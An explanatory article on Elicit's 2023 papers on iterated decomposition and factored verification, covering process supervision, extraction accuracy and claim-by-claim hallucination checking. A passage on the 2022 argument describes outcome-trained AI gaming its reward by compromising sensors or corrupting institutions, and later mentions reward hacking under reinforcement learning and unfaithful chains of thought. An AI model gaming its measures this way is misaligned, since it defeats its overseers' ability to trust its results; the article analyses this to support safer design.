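# Iterated Decomposition and Factored Verification: Andreas Stuhlmüller's Two 2023 Papers on Checking AI Reasoning Step by Step

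## Judging an AI system by its steps or by its results

Iterated decomposition and factored verification are two methods for checking, piece by piece, the work of a language model, a program that produces text. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a researcher who cofounded the nonprofit Ought and now runs the company Elicit, co-wrote the papers that introduced them. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, January 2023) describes a way to improve a model's answers to questions about scientific papers. A programmer splits the job into visible steps, finds the step that fails and repairs it. Accuracy rose on all three tasks tested. In *Factored Verification* (October 2023), George and Stuhlmüller split summaries into claims, had a model check every claim against the source text and used the criticisms to revise the summaries. This lowered the number of unsupported claims they detected for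 each model they tested.

The two papers carry the names of different organisations, but much the same people worked on both. Elicit began as an Ought product, a research assistant for searching and summarising academic literature. On 25 September 2023 the board of Ought (2023) announced that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The new company bought the intellectual property and took on most of the staff. Ought kept an equity stake and expected to do very little for the next few years. Elicit had $9 million in seed funding and, by its own count, more than 200,000 researchers using the product each month. In a statement that October, Elicit committed itself to process supervision and to building on Ought's earlier research.

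In April 2022, Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, the other cofounder of Elicit, explained what they meant by process supervision in a post for Ought titled *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*.

### Outcomes and processes

Outcome supervision means checking or rewarding only the final result. Most machine learning works this way. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve a score. Stuhlmüller and Byun use the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi without studying human games. One of its three networks looks like a model of the world, since it takes a state and a move and returns the next state. But training adjusts all three together to increase reward, so this network doesn't have to represent anything a person would recognise as a board position, as long as its output is useful to the other two.

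Process supervision means checking or rewarding the individual steps a system takes to reach an answer. People rely on something similar when they trust a thing that has no track record. The engineers of the James Webb Space Telescope had never seen a telescope like it unfold in space, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

Literature review was the case closest to Ought's own work, and the post illustrates it with a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or harm them. An outcome-based system might be a single network that maps the question to an answer and is trained to give answers people rate highly. A process-based system would follow a procedure that a careful reader could write down. It would first establish what kind of iron is at issue and what benefit the person hopes for, then search for papers. It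 would check whether each study addresses the question, has participants who resemble the person asking, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has a tolerable risk of bias. It would discard any study that failed one of these tests and summarise the rest. If no studies were left, it would loosen the question and search again.

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that this is "far from a great process", but a reader can inspect it and object. If the system recommends iron when the only study that passed the screening enrolled anaemic athletes, a reader can trace the fault to the step that compared populations. A reader couldn't do this with a single network, even one with a good record on other questions, because it has no separate steps to inspect.

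Most real systems fall between the two. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, made searches that people could see, but OpenAI used ratings of its final answers to train it to choose those searches.

### Why the steps have to stand alone

A procedure like the one for iron works only if each step makes sense on its own. For example, given only a study and a short description of the person asking, someone must be able to judge whether the study's participants resemble that person. Factored cognition is the idea that a hard task can be solved by splitting it into small subtasks of this kind. Stuhlmüller and Byun call reducing a task to such subtasks the fundamental problem in building a process-based system. Once a designer has done this, people can demonstrate each subtask or give feedback on it, instead of only judging the whole.

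Ought first studied the problem with people in place of models. In a May 2018 talk, *Factored Cognition*, Stuhlmüller described a system of "cognitive workspaces". Each workspace holds one question, and one person has a short time, perhaps 15 minutes, to make progress on it. That person can reply, take notes or ask sub-questions, which go to other people in other workspaces, and a budget limits how far the tree of questions can grow. Each person sees only their question and the answers to their own sub-questions, though a message can point to something large, such as a whole book. The system deliberately keeps people from building up private knowledge of the problem, so anything that influences the final answer has to pass through a written message that a supervisor can read. In the 2023 papers, a call to a language model replaces the person. The call receives a prompt, returns some text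 and keeps no memory of the exchange.

Stuhlmüller acknowledged in the talk that not all thinking may divide so neatly. The scheme can in principle run any algorithm, so if it failed on some problem, it would be because people working in short, isolated stints could not come up with the right one. His example of a hard case was an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who has worked through the earlier chapters brings concepts and instincts to it that took a long time to form. Strangers with 15 minutes each would have to put all of that into writing, and Stuhlmüller did not know quite how they would do it.

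### The 2022 argument

Stuhlmüller and Byun made a five-step argument against outcome supervision. They gave most of the credit for it to the researchers Paul Christiano, who sat on Ought's board, and Jonathan Uesato.

1. Many of the tasks that matter most supply no outcomes to learn from. Nobody can wait thirty years to grade a thirty-year forecast, and policy and theoretical research have the same difficulty. Data are plentiful for short tasks, such as holding a viewer's attention or persuading someone in a brief conversation. AI that learns from outcomes will therefore tend to get good at persuasion before it gets good at planning. A process-based system could take on the long tasks, because it needs judgements only about short steps.
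2. Where people can measure outcomes, a capable enough system will game the measure. Designers cannot specify everything they want, so they reward a proxy, and the proxy does not fully separate things that are good from things that seem good. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easier route to a high score, it will eventually happen. Designers who understand the role of every component may be able to avoid this.
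3. Outcome training is hard to reverse once it is entrenched. Take a system of well-understood parts and tune them jointly for an overall score: the score goes up, and the parts stop meaning what they used to mean. A process-based system might also preserve itself, if it contained a reviewer that rejected any change that blurred a component's role, but the authors thought this pull looked much weaker.
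4. Which kind of system will prevail is undecided. In 2022 most software used machine learning only for small, separate jobs such as ranking search results, and this put process ahead. In computer vision and language processing, however, end-to-end training had already displaced more structured systems.
5. So developers must make process-based methods competitive early. If advanced AI causes trouble, people will want to switch, and they can switch only to something that works.

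There is reason to expect process-based systems to be more useful, because outcome data is lacking, and safer, because outcome-trained systems can game the measures used to train them. The two claims are independent, although Stuhlmüller and Byun expected them to converge as AI systems came to make most decisions. The choice is urgent because outcome-trained systems could become entrenched. If developers could dismantle such a system at any time, they could use it until it misbehaved and then switch to a process-based one.

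Reppert and colleagues restate much of this at the start of their paper, and forecast more bluntly that without scalable infrastructure, outcome-based training "will eventually crush" process supervision on performance. Their workflow and software are meant to supply some of that infrastructure. In a companion post on its theory of change, Ought set two tests of success for Elicit. The product should increase the amount of good reasoning in the world, and it should be a working example of a scalable system built from steps that people understand. Stuhlmüller has continued to worry about gaming. Elicit's January 2025 post *Against RL* argues against reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward and which Stuhlmüller expects to produce reward hacking by default.

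### Several things under one name

Researchers use "process supervision" for practices that have little in common except that they involve steps. Reppert and colleagues clarify the term in an appendix by discussing the meanings of "process" and "supervision" separately.

In their scheme, processes vary in four ways: causality, content, designer and purpose. Causality is whether the steps actually lead to the answer. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may have relied on that reasoning or reached the answer some other way, and a reader cannot tell which from the text alone. But if one model call writes the reasoning and a second call receives it, with no other information that would let it solve the task directly, the reasoning must have contributed to the answer. Content is what the steps do, such as bringing in more of a long paper, using a search engine or applying several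 criteria to one question. The designer is whoever decides how the steps fit together, which may be a developer, a user, the model or a mixture of them. Purpose is the reason for using steps, which may be to get better answers, to follow an ideal of good reasoning or to make the work easier to supervise.

Supervision varies in three ways. Its goal may be to fix a flaw in the program, to catch errors while the program runs, to decide whether to trust an answer, or to produce a signal for training the model. The supervisor may be the developer, the user or another language model. The supervisor also may or may not know the right answer, and one who does not can judge the steps only by their logic and consistency.

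These distinctions separate three practices that are easy to confuse. Some researchers reward steps in training to change the model itself. Uesato and colleagues did this in 2022 with mathematical word problems, comparing feedback on the steps with feedback on the final answer. According to Reppert and colleagues' summary, feedback on steps made the reasoning more correct and easier to interpret, but required more human labelling. It remains an open question whether the steps produce the answer, since a model can get full marks for steps that its answer does not depend on.

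A user or an automatic monitor can check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for mistakes or reasons to distrust the result without changing the model. This check works only if the written reasoning actually led to the answer. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model-generated reasoning* (2023), by researchers at Anthropic, addresses the concern that stated reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual reasoning by having the model break the question into parts. In a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Radically Better Reasoning*, Stuhlmüller suggested a different kind of evidence, the record of a model's tool calls. When a model uses tools to read a paper, this record lists the passages it opened. If it never opened the methods section, a conclusion that depends on the methods has no support, whatever the chain of thought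 contains.

A fixed program of small model calls sets out the steps outside the model. The program determines what each call receives and where its output goes, so a developer can make an answer depend on the steps before it, even if nobody has rewarded the model for good steps. The model's reasoning within each call is still opaque. According to The Cognitive Revolution's interview, Elicit still uses a version of this approach, but an AI agent now writes the program in a small special-purpose language, and Elicit's software runs it as written.

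Both 2023 papers use programs made up of small calls, but they differ on every dimension of supervision. Reppert and colleagues classify their own work using the taxonomy. George and Stuhlmüller do not use it, but their method fits into it as follows.

| Dimension | Iterated decomposition | Factored verification |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Earlier calls supply the material for later ones | Criticisms of claims feed the revision |
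| Content | Mostly making better use of a long paper | Comparing single claims with their sources |
| Designer | Developer, with occasional choices by the model | Developer |
| Purpose | Better answers, from steps that people can follow and check | Detecting and reducing unsupported claims |
| Goal of supervision | Improving the program | Correcting errors in each summary |
| Supervisor | Developer | Language model |
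| Right answer known? | Always | No, only the source text |

In iterated decomposition, the developer compares the program's answers with a gold standard, a reference answer that people wrote, and uses any disagreement between the two to look for the faulty step. This would not work for the forecasts in the 2022 argument, because their outcomes would not be known for decades.

Factored verification is closer to that situation, because the model revises a summary without a reference summary or human help. George and Stuhlmüller connect it to scalable oversight, the ability to give accurate feedback to AI systems even when they surpass human performance. The word "process" fits their method less well, because the method checks claims taken from the finished summary rather than the steps the model took to write it. A person can inspect the checker's reasoning, but cannot see how the model came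 to write an unsupported sentence.

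## Iterated decomposition: finding and repairing the step that fails

Iterated decomposition, as Reppert and colleagues describe it, has five steps:

1. Write a minimal decomposition, which divides the task into a few subtasks that a language model can perform.
2. Run it on a set of test inputs that have gold-standard answers.
3. Score the results, by hand or with a language model.
4. Look through the intermediate inputs and outputs behind each wrong answer to find the subtask that failed.
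5. Repair that subtask. The developer can split it further, give it more context, have the model reason in writing before it answers, or simply reword the prompt.

The developer then repeats the cycle from the second step until the program performs well or the time and computing budget run out.

The fourth step is laborious without software, because a program that asks a question about every paragraph of a paper can make hundreds of calls to the model. Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source tool, for this step. While a Python program runs, ICE records every call with its inputs and outputs, and any intermediate values the developer wants to keep. The developer reads this record, called an execution trace, in a web browser. One view shows the calls as a tree, in the order they ran. Another shows them in a table that the developer can sort and filter, for example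 to compare all calls to one function. A third shows a single call with its source code and exact prompt, and colours the text that the program inserted into the prompt.

Ought tried the workflow on three tasks and made its own gold standards for the two that involved medical trials. Two workers on the data-labelling platform Surge answered each question separately, and an Ought employee then wrote the final answer, often making substantial changes. The team also corrected errors in the gold standards when it noticed them during scoring. This may have favoured the programs slightly, since people are more likely to recheck a gold standard when a program's answer differs from it.

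### Did the trial use a placebo?

The first task was to read the report of a randomised controlled trial, decide whether the trial used a placebo, and describe the placebo if there was one. Ought chose this task partly because it was fairly easy and decomposition would probably succeed.

The baseline was select-then-generate, the method Elicit used at the time. A ranking model called monoT5 picked the paragraph most relevant to the question. Then text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model, answered from that paragraph alone or replied that the excerpt did not mention the answer. This program correctly classified 71% of 48 trials that the team had held back for testing. It correctly described the placebo in 25% of the 20 trials that had one.

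All 14 misclassified trials had used a placebo, but in each case monoT5 failed to pick the paragraph with the clearest evidence of it. In ten cases the program found no evidence of a placebo. In the other four it found a passing mention, but text-davinci-002 did not conclude from it that the trial had used one. For a trial of vitamin C in patients with sepsis, for example, monoT5 chose a paragraph about secondary outcomes that compared the vitamin group with the placebo group. The paper described the placebo, a dextrose solution without the vitamin, elsewhere.

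The team based its repair on how its own members read such papers. They had noticed that almost every paper describes its trial arms, the groups that receive different treatments, and that one arm is usually easy to recognise as the placebo. They had also noticed that many paragraphs contain evidence about the question, some of it contradictory. The new program therefore worked out the answer in two ways:

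- **From the arms.** The program ranked paragraphs by comparing them in pairs, used the best ones to name the arms, and described each arm. It then asked whether any arm looked like a placebo and whether participants could tell which arm they were in. If they could, the trial did not really have a placebo.
- **From the paragraphs.** The program asked about each paragraph separately. If any paragraph indicated that there was no placebo, the answer was no. Otherwise, a single paragraph that indicated a placebo was enough for a yes.

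A final step combined the two answers. It returned yes if either method gave a yes and the other did not contradict it.

Classification accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, or 47 of 48 trials (p = 0.0004). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two programs were equally good. Because papers often scatter the details needed for descriptions, the program now ranked the paragraphs and answered from several of the best. Description accuracy rose from 25% to 65%, or from 5 to 13 of 20 trials (p = 0.025).

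But when the team read the new program's traces, it found that the reasoning about arms had contributed almost nothing to classification. One trace covers a trial that gave communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo. The program named both arms correctly and noted that the placebo came in an identical bottle. But when asked in the next call whether participants could tell which arm they were in, the model answered yes. The arms method therefore returned "unclear", and the correct answer came from the paragraphs. The same thing happened every time the arms method tentatively identified a placebo. Nearly all of the improvement came from asking about every paragraph, which the team could not have learned from the accuracy score alone.

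Ought also tried a keyword rule that used no language model. If a paper contained a term such as "open-label", the rule classified the trial as having no placebo. Otherwise it looked for words like "placebo" and used the first sentence with a match as the description. The rule classified 94% of the trials correctly, only two fewer trials than the full program, but it described just 10% of the placebos correctly. The rise in classification accuracy therefore mainly reflects how weak the baseline was, and the descriptions are a better test of the new program.

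Another method used for comparison put as much of the paper as would fit into one prompt, with a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the prompt and answer together. It scored 69% on classification and 30% on description. The final program scored 65% on description, which is a large difference, but the evidence for it is weaker with only 20 trials (p = 0.06).

### Following participants through a trial

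The second task was to identify the trials in a paper, which the team called experiments, then identify the arms of each trial, and then describe how well the participants in each arm kept to the treatment (adherence). Some papers give much of this information in a standard flow chart called a CONSORT diagram. In Ought's experience, only about half of recent trials include one, and the diagrams are very often incomplete.

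The select-then-generate baseline scored 40% on experiments, 55% on arms and 53% on adherence. The results list 50 items each for experiments and arms, but 55% of 50 is 27.5, so the team may have given partial credit or scored fewer items. Adherence has 135 answers, one for each arm.

The papers contained information about adherence for only 56 of those 135 arms. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would have been right for the other 79, or about 59% of the total, which is better than the baseline did. Reppert and colleagues do not give this figure, but it follows from their counts. In their error analysis, they found that the baseline had answered "not mentioned" for 51 of the 56 arms with information, in every case because monoT5 had picked a paragraph without the answer. When they supplied the right passages and left the answering step unchanged, accuracy rose to 77%.

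The team therefore worked on selection first. It trained small classifiers to recognise relevant paragraphs. These did well, but they needed labelled data and were harder to interpret than some of the later methods. The team then found a method that needed no training on the task. It gave text-davinci-002 the question and one paragraph, and measured the probability the model assigned to the reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt." If that probability was low, the paragraph probably contained something useful.

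The score for a paragraph is

$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens of the reply. The term $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. Its reciprocal, $1/s$, is called perplexity, and it is high when the model finds the text surprising.

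Suppose the reply had only three tokens. After a paragraph about how researchers recruited patients, the model might give each token a probability of 0.9. The score would be 0.9 and the perplexity about 1.1. After a paragraph reporting that 49 of 63 participants completed six weeks of treatment, the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. Their product is 0.064, so the score is the cube root, 0.4, and the perplexity is 2.5. The program would rank the second paragraph higher.

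In the version that worked best, the program kept every paragraph with a perplexity above a threshold, which was the same for all tasks, and passed them to the answering step in their original order. Recall, the share of relevant paragraphs that the program found, rose from 0.09 to 0.76 on adherence. The method was also better at telling trial arms apart than monoT5, which often chose a paragraph about adherence in the wrong arm. With the new selection step, accuracy reached 55% on experiments, 78% on arms and 61% on adherence. The adherence score was still only slightly better than always answering "not mentioned".

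The traces also showed that the answering step often gave too little detail, because the prompt did not make clear what a good answer should include. For one paper on nutrition in nursing homes, the program answered that both groups had good compliance but left out that daily intake averaged about 400 kcal. The team added worked examples to the prompt, each with a question, a supporting paragraph and an expert's answer. The examples came from the gold standards, and even choosing them at random helped. With the examples in the prompt, the model included the 400 kcal figure.

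With both repairs, accuracy reached 70% on experiments, 86% on arms and 70% on adherence. For adherence, the improvement over the baseline has a p-value of 0.006. Reppert and colleagues note that the true p-value is somewhat higher, because their test treats every arm as independent and arms from the same paper are related. The number of arms for which the program wrongly answered "not mentioned" fell from 51 to 18. But cases where the program reported adherence information that was not in the gold standard rose from 6 to 12, and answers with irrelevant information rose from 1 to 6. In one case the program reported how many children had entered a study and how long the follow-up lasted, neither of which concerns adherence.

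Two additional steps, pruning and decontextualising, were less successful. In pruning, the model looked at all the selected paragraphs together and kept only those it needed. On experiments, this doubled the share of selected paragraphs that were relevant, from 0.14 to 0.29, but recall fell from 0.77 to 0.54. Final accuracy rose by five points on experiments but fell by eight on arms and seven on adherence. In decontextualising, a model added context from earlier paragraphs in square brackets so that each paragraph would make sense alone. Compared with better selection alone, this raised accuracy on experiments from 55% to 65% but lowered it on arms from 78% to 75% and on adherence from 61% to 54%.

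### Where the improvements came from

The third task tested whether the same repairs would work in another field. QASPER is a dataset of 5,049 questions about papers on natural language processing, with answers by experts in the field. Ought sampled 100 questions, left out any that required a table or figure, and counted an answer as correct if it meant the same as the expert's. It used the methods from the participant task, with new worked examples from QASPER. Accuracy rose from 38% to 55% with better selection, and to 69% when the examples were added. Pruning again did not help, with accuracy at 53%. The version that did best on the participant task also did best on these new questions. This is useful evidence because the team had compared seven versions of the participant program on the same test set, so the best version's lead there may have been partly luck.

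| Task | Baseline | Better selection | Better selection and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Trial arms | 55% | 78% | 86% |
| Adherence | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| QASPER | 38% | 55% | 69% |

Better selection added between 8 and 23 percentage points, and the examples added between 8 and 15. The gain from selection combines several changes, since the new program replaced a specialised ranking model with text-davinci-002 and could read several paragraphs instead of one. The gain did not appear in every task. When Ought used perplexity to select paragraphs in the placebo task, classification scored 65% and description 10%, both below the baseline.

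None of the gains in the table came from dividing the reasoning into finer steps. The program still selected passages and then answered from them, and attempts to add a step in between had mixed results at best. Only the placebo program divided the reasoning much further, and the traces indicate that its improvement came from asking the question about every paragraph, which is a finer division of the paper rather than of the reasoning.

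### How accurately Elicit extracts data now

Elicit has changed its models since 2023, so its recent results reflect better models as well as any improvement in its workflow. In 2025, Elicit reported that its product for systematic reviews (structured surveys of all the research on a question) extracted data with 94% accuracy. A language model judged the answers against 128 gold standards. In Elicit's earlier tests, such judgements had agreed with manual checks 89% of the time. That 11% disagreement rate is higher than the 6% error rate reported for the product, so the 94% figure is rather uncertain.

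The company also cited two outside evaluations. VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm that used Elicit for a review of educational interventions, found 1,502 of 1,511 extractions (99.4%) correct. A team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested Elicit on fisheries management papers and found that it almost never missed information. The same study found 27% false positives, a figure that is missing from Elicit's post but appears in the *Elicit AI Data Extraction Guide for Clinical Papers* (2026) by IntuitionLabs, a consulting firm.

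In 2026, Elicit gave a figure of 96% for data on methods, participants and interventions. This agrees with the 95.6% reported in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, November 2026), which compared the tool's output on 319 extraction tasks with published tables from 28 Cochrane reviews, a widely used series of medical reviews. The evaluation was not independent, because four of its eight authors work at Elicit, including Ben Rachbach, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper. The other four work at Pfizer.

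Elicit also cites a randomised noninferiority trial, which tests whether one method is worse than another by more than a fixed margin. The company says Elicit's hallucination rate was 1.0% across 5,100 data points, matching that of experienced human reviewers. This rate counts invented information but not omissions. IntuitionLabs describes a February 2026 preprint that may report the same trial. It compared people who used Elicit to help extract data from 50 trials with people who worked without it, and found an average time saving of about 25 minutes, as timed by the participants. If this is the same trial, the 1.0% may describe people working with Elicit rather than Elicit alone.

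Independent studies have found more mixed results. *Evaluating the AI Tool Elicit as a Semi Automated Second Reviewer* (2025) compared Elicit with human reviewers on 602 data points from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin conditions. Elicit was 81.4% accurate and the human reviewers 86.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since the human reviewers also scored well below 95%, Elicit's lower accuracy may partly reflect a harder task or a stricter standard.

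Accuracy also depends on the kind of information. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, another 2025 comparison, Elicit found all the relevant data in 80 of 90 extractions from 30 articles. It did so for study design in all 30 articles, for population in 28, and for questions specific to the review in only 22.

Bianchi, Vogt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, compared Elicit with a human reviewer on seven kinds of information from 20 randomised trials. Elicit extracted more than the reviewer in 29.3% of cases, the same in 20.7% and only part of what the reviewer did in 45.7%, and its answer deviated from the reviewer's in 4.3%. It did worst on the effects of the intervention, where 19 of its 20 extractions matched the reviewer's only in part. The 95.6% figure from Tang and colleagues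 does not cover intervention effects, because they tested extraction only for methods, participants and interventions.

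## Factored verification: checking a summary claim by claim

Ought could score its answers about placebos against a gold standard, but a summary of several papers has no single correct version, so George and Stuhlmüller checked each claim in a summary against the source text. They count a claim as a hallucination if the source text given to the model does not support it, even if the claim is true. For example, if the source describes how a public transport policy was implemented and the summary adds that the policy was aimed at sustainability problems, the addition is a hallucination unless the source explicitly states that goal.

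### Scoring a summary

Detection has four steps:

1. A language model lists all the claims in the summary.
2. For each claim, a separate call receives the source and that claim, and estimates the probability that the source supports it.
3. The program multiplies these probabilities to get the probability that the whole summary is correct.
4. It compares the product with a threshold and labels the summary as faithful or hallucinated.

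The program used the base GPT-4 model, from before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. It showed the model some worked examples and read off the probability of the answer "Yes". ChatGPT's probabilities were not available, so the program had ChatGPT write out its reasoning with quotations from the source and then answer yes or no, which the program treated as 1 or 0.

The third step is

$$P_{\text{summary}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_{\text{claim}_i}$$

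Multiplying the claims' probabilities gives a long summary a lower score than a short one even when every claim is equally well supported, yet the same threshold applies to both. If each claim has a probability of 0.95, a summary with three claims scores about 0.86 and one with ten scores about 0.60.

Multiplying also assumes that the claims are right or wrong independently of each other, an assumption George and Stuhlmüller made for simplicity. Errors in a summary often occur together. If the model misread which group of patients received a drug, several sentences may repeat the mistake. The chance that all ten claims are correct would then be higher than 0.60, and it would reach 0.95 if the errors always occurred together. The assumption makes no difference for ChatGPT, because a product of ones and zeros is 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise.

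They set the threshold by running GPT-4 on 1,000 training examples and averaging the products for faithful and hallucinated summaries. As printed, their rule labels a summary as hallucinated if its product is *greater* than the threshold. "Greater" is apparently a slip for "less", since a high product means the summary is probably correct.

### Results on HaluEval

George and Stuhlmüller first tested detection on a public benchmark of news summaries. In *HaluEval* (2023), Li, Cheng and colleagues took 10,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with their existing summaries, and had ChatGPT write a plausible but hallucinated summary of each. The detector has to decide whether a given summary contains a hallucination, so guessing would score about 50%. These are the accuracies on 4,000 examples:

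| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer after worked examples | 58.5% | 30.9% |
| Chain of thought | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| Listing and checking all claims in one prompt | 63.3% | not tested |
| Factored verification | 71.2% | 76.2% |

With ChatGPT, factored verification beat chain of thought by ten percentage points. Most of this gain seems to come from checking each claim in a separate call, since listing and checking the claims in a single prompt added only two points. The first two ChatGPT figures come from Li and colleagues, but George and Stuhlmüller reran the direct prompt on their sample and got a similar result, 59.9%. They suspect that a quirk of the direct prompt explains GPT-4's 30.9%, which is worse than guessing.

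With GPT-4, the gain over chain of thought was only 0.7 points, or 28 summaries out of 4,000, which could be chance. The comparison may also understate the value of splitting summaries into claims, because the factored version didn't use written reasoning. But in the tests in *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting single claims into smaller facts also left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged, and it cost two to four times as much.

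HaluEval's labels are unreliable. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models check the summaries labeled faithful, sentence by sentence. In 14% of these summaries, all five models flagged at least one sentence, and a human reviewer confirmed 24 of 27 such sentences as unfaithful. If that sample is typical, about one in eight summaries labeled faithful has an error, and a perfect checker would score only about 94%. The 76.2% therefore somewhat understates how well a strict checker performs.

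In Li and colleagues' own test, ChatGPT missed 3,868 errors in summaries, of which 3,106 involved statements that were factually correct but conflicted with the article. A checker that relies on its general knowledge will tend to accept such statements, so George and Stuhlmüller sensibly insist on quotations from the source.

### Summaries of eight abstracts

The main experiment used 200 anonymised Elicit searches, each with the abstracts of eight top results. A model had to summarise what the papers said about the question and cite a paper for each claim. To reduce computation, George and Stuhlmüller treated each sentence as one claim, checked only sentences with citations, and gave the checker only the abstracts that the sentence cited. The checker wrote a criticism of the sentence and then answered yes or no to whether the abstracts supported it, with instructions to answer no if the support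 was only partial.

In one example, a summary said Propper (2002) found that GP fundholders (British family doctors with budgets to buy some hospital care) got shorter waiting times for their patients. The abstract said only that the study investigated whether they did. The full paper may well report this result, but the model had only the abstract.

To revise a summary, the program joins the criticisms of all the unsupported sentences into a factored critique. A model then rewrites the summary to address each criticism, with instructions to keep everything else the same. If the checker finds no errors, the program leaves the summary unchanged.

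George and Stuhlmüller compared this with plain self-correction, in which GPT-4 criticised its whole summary at once and then revised it. This raised the average number of detected hallucinations from 1.55 to 2.13. They wrote on Elicit's blog that such self-correction can "correct" statements that were true. But the plain version was at a disadvantage, because its prompt called for "VERY harsh long and detailed" feedback, while the factored version could approve a sentence. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from splitting up the summary.

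The factored critiques lowered the count for all four models. The figures below are averages per summary before and after revision. ChatGPT here means the GPT-3.5 version with a 16,000-token context, and Claude Instant is a smaller Anthropic model than Claude 2.

| Model | Reported hallucinations | Summaries with a reported hallucination | Adjusted hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.26 → 0.69 | 63.25% → 40% | 0.84 → 0.46 |
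| ChatGPT | 0.93 → 0.735 | 54% → 41.63% | 0.62 → 0.49 |
| Claude 2 | 2.32 → 1.43 | 83% → 71.5% | 1.55 → 0.95 |
| Claude Instant | 2.35 → 1.86 | 87% → 81.5% | 1.57 → 1.24 |

George and Stuhlmüller inspected about a hundred claims that GPT-4 had checked. They agreed every time it labeled a claim supported, but only 66% of the time when it labeled one unsupported, so the adjusted figures are two thirds of the reported ones. Many of the real errors were subtle, such as citing two abstracts for a claim that only one supported, slightly exaggerating a finding, confusing a study's purpose with its outcome, or implying a link between two separate findings.

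This correction is rough. Even if GPT-4 had flagged 50 of the hundred claims, the 66% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The correction is based on GPT-4's verdicts, but the table also uses it for ChatGPT's verdicts and for revised summaries, where the share of false alarms may differ. The perfect agreement on supported claims is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the human checkers had nothing to alert them to an error when GPT-4 had not flagged a claim. According to the blog post, they at first missed over half of the true hallucinations and found them only after reading the model's reasoning.

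### When the critic is also the judge

An appendix to the paper breaks down the GPT-4 and ChatGPT hallucination counts, before and after revision, by which model wrote the summary, which criticised it and which acted as judge. The same unrevised GPT-4 summaries averaged 1.55 hallucinations with GPT-4 as judge and 0.84 with ChatGPT.

| Writer | Critic | GPT-4 as judge | ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
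| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 1.55 → 0.51 (−67%) | not reported |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 1.55 → 1.19 (−23%) | 0.84 → 0.37 (−56%) |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.89 → 0.45 (−49%) | 0.97 → 0.85 (−12%) |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.89 → 0.98 (+10%) | 0.97 → 0.66 (−32%) |

Revision helped much more when the critic and the judge were the same model. Each of the last three rows keeps the writer and critic fixed and changes only the judge, and the reduction is 33 to 42 points larger when the judge matches the critic. In the third row, ChatGPT as judge found only a 12% improvement, even though the critic was the stronger model. The critic's strength could also explain some of the differences. When GPT-4 judged its own summaries, the count fell to 0.51 with GPT-4's criticisms but only to 1.19 with ChatGPT's, possibly because ChatGPT missed more errors.

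A likely reason is that the critic and the judge do nearly the same task. If GPT-4 objects to a sentence and the writer changes it to meet the objection, GPT-4 will probably accept the new version, even if the objection was wrong, as about a third of GPT-4's were. The change is then counted as removing a hallucination, although the original sentence didn't contain one.

When the judge differed from the critic, the changes were −23% (from 1.55 to 1.19), −12% and +10%. George and Stuhlmüller give no error bars, and with 200 summaries in each condition, the last two changes could easily be due to chance. Only the 23% fall is good evidence that a different model would also detect the improvement.

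The judges don't seem to have favoured their own summaries. GPT-4 found more hallucinations in its own summaries than in ChatGPT's, and ChatGPT found slightly more in its own than in GPT-4's. But *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that such comparisons mix a judge's bias with the real quality of the writing. Separating the two requires gold-standard judgements, which this experiment did not have.

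The main figures for GPT-4 and ChatGPT average over these combinations, and the GPT-4 figure before revision appears to contain an error. The reported 1.26 is the mean of 1.55 and 0.97, but 0.97 is ChatGPT's count for its own summaries. The correct second number is 0.84, which gives a mean of 1.195. The percentage of summaries with a hallucination has the same problem and should be 58.75% instead of 63.25%. With the correction, the adjusted rate is about 0.80 instead of 0.84, and revision lowers the count by 42% instead of 45%. The mix of judges matters more than this error, because the figure after revision, 0.69, averages only three combinations, and in two of them the critic was also the judge.

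Only ChatGPT judged the Claude summaries, so the fairest comparison uses ChatGPT's counts for every model. Before revision, it counted 0.84 hallucinations per summary for GPT-4, 0.97 for ChatGPT, 2.32 for Claude 2 and 2.35 for Claude Instant. The Claude models still have the most hallucinations, but GPT-4's counts might have differed.

### Chain-of-Verification

George and Stuhlmüller describe their method as effectively the same as one that a group at Meta and ETH Zürich developed at the same time. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions to check its facts, answer them and revise the draft. The main difference is that their model had no source text and had to answer from memory.

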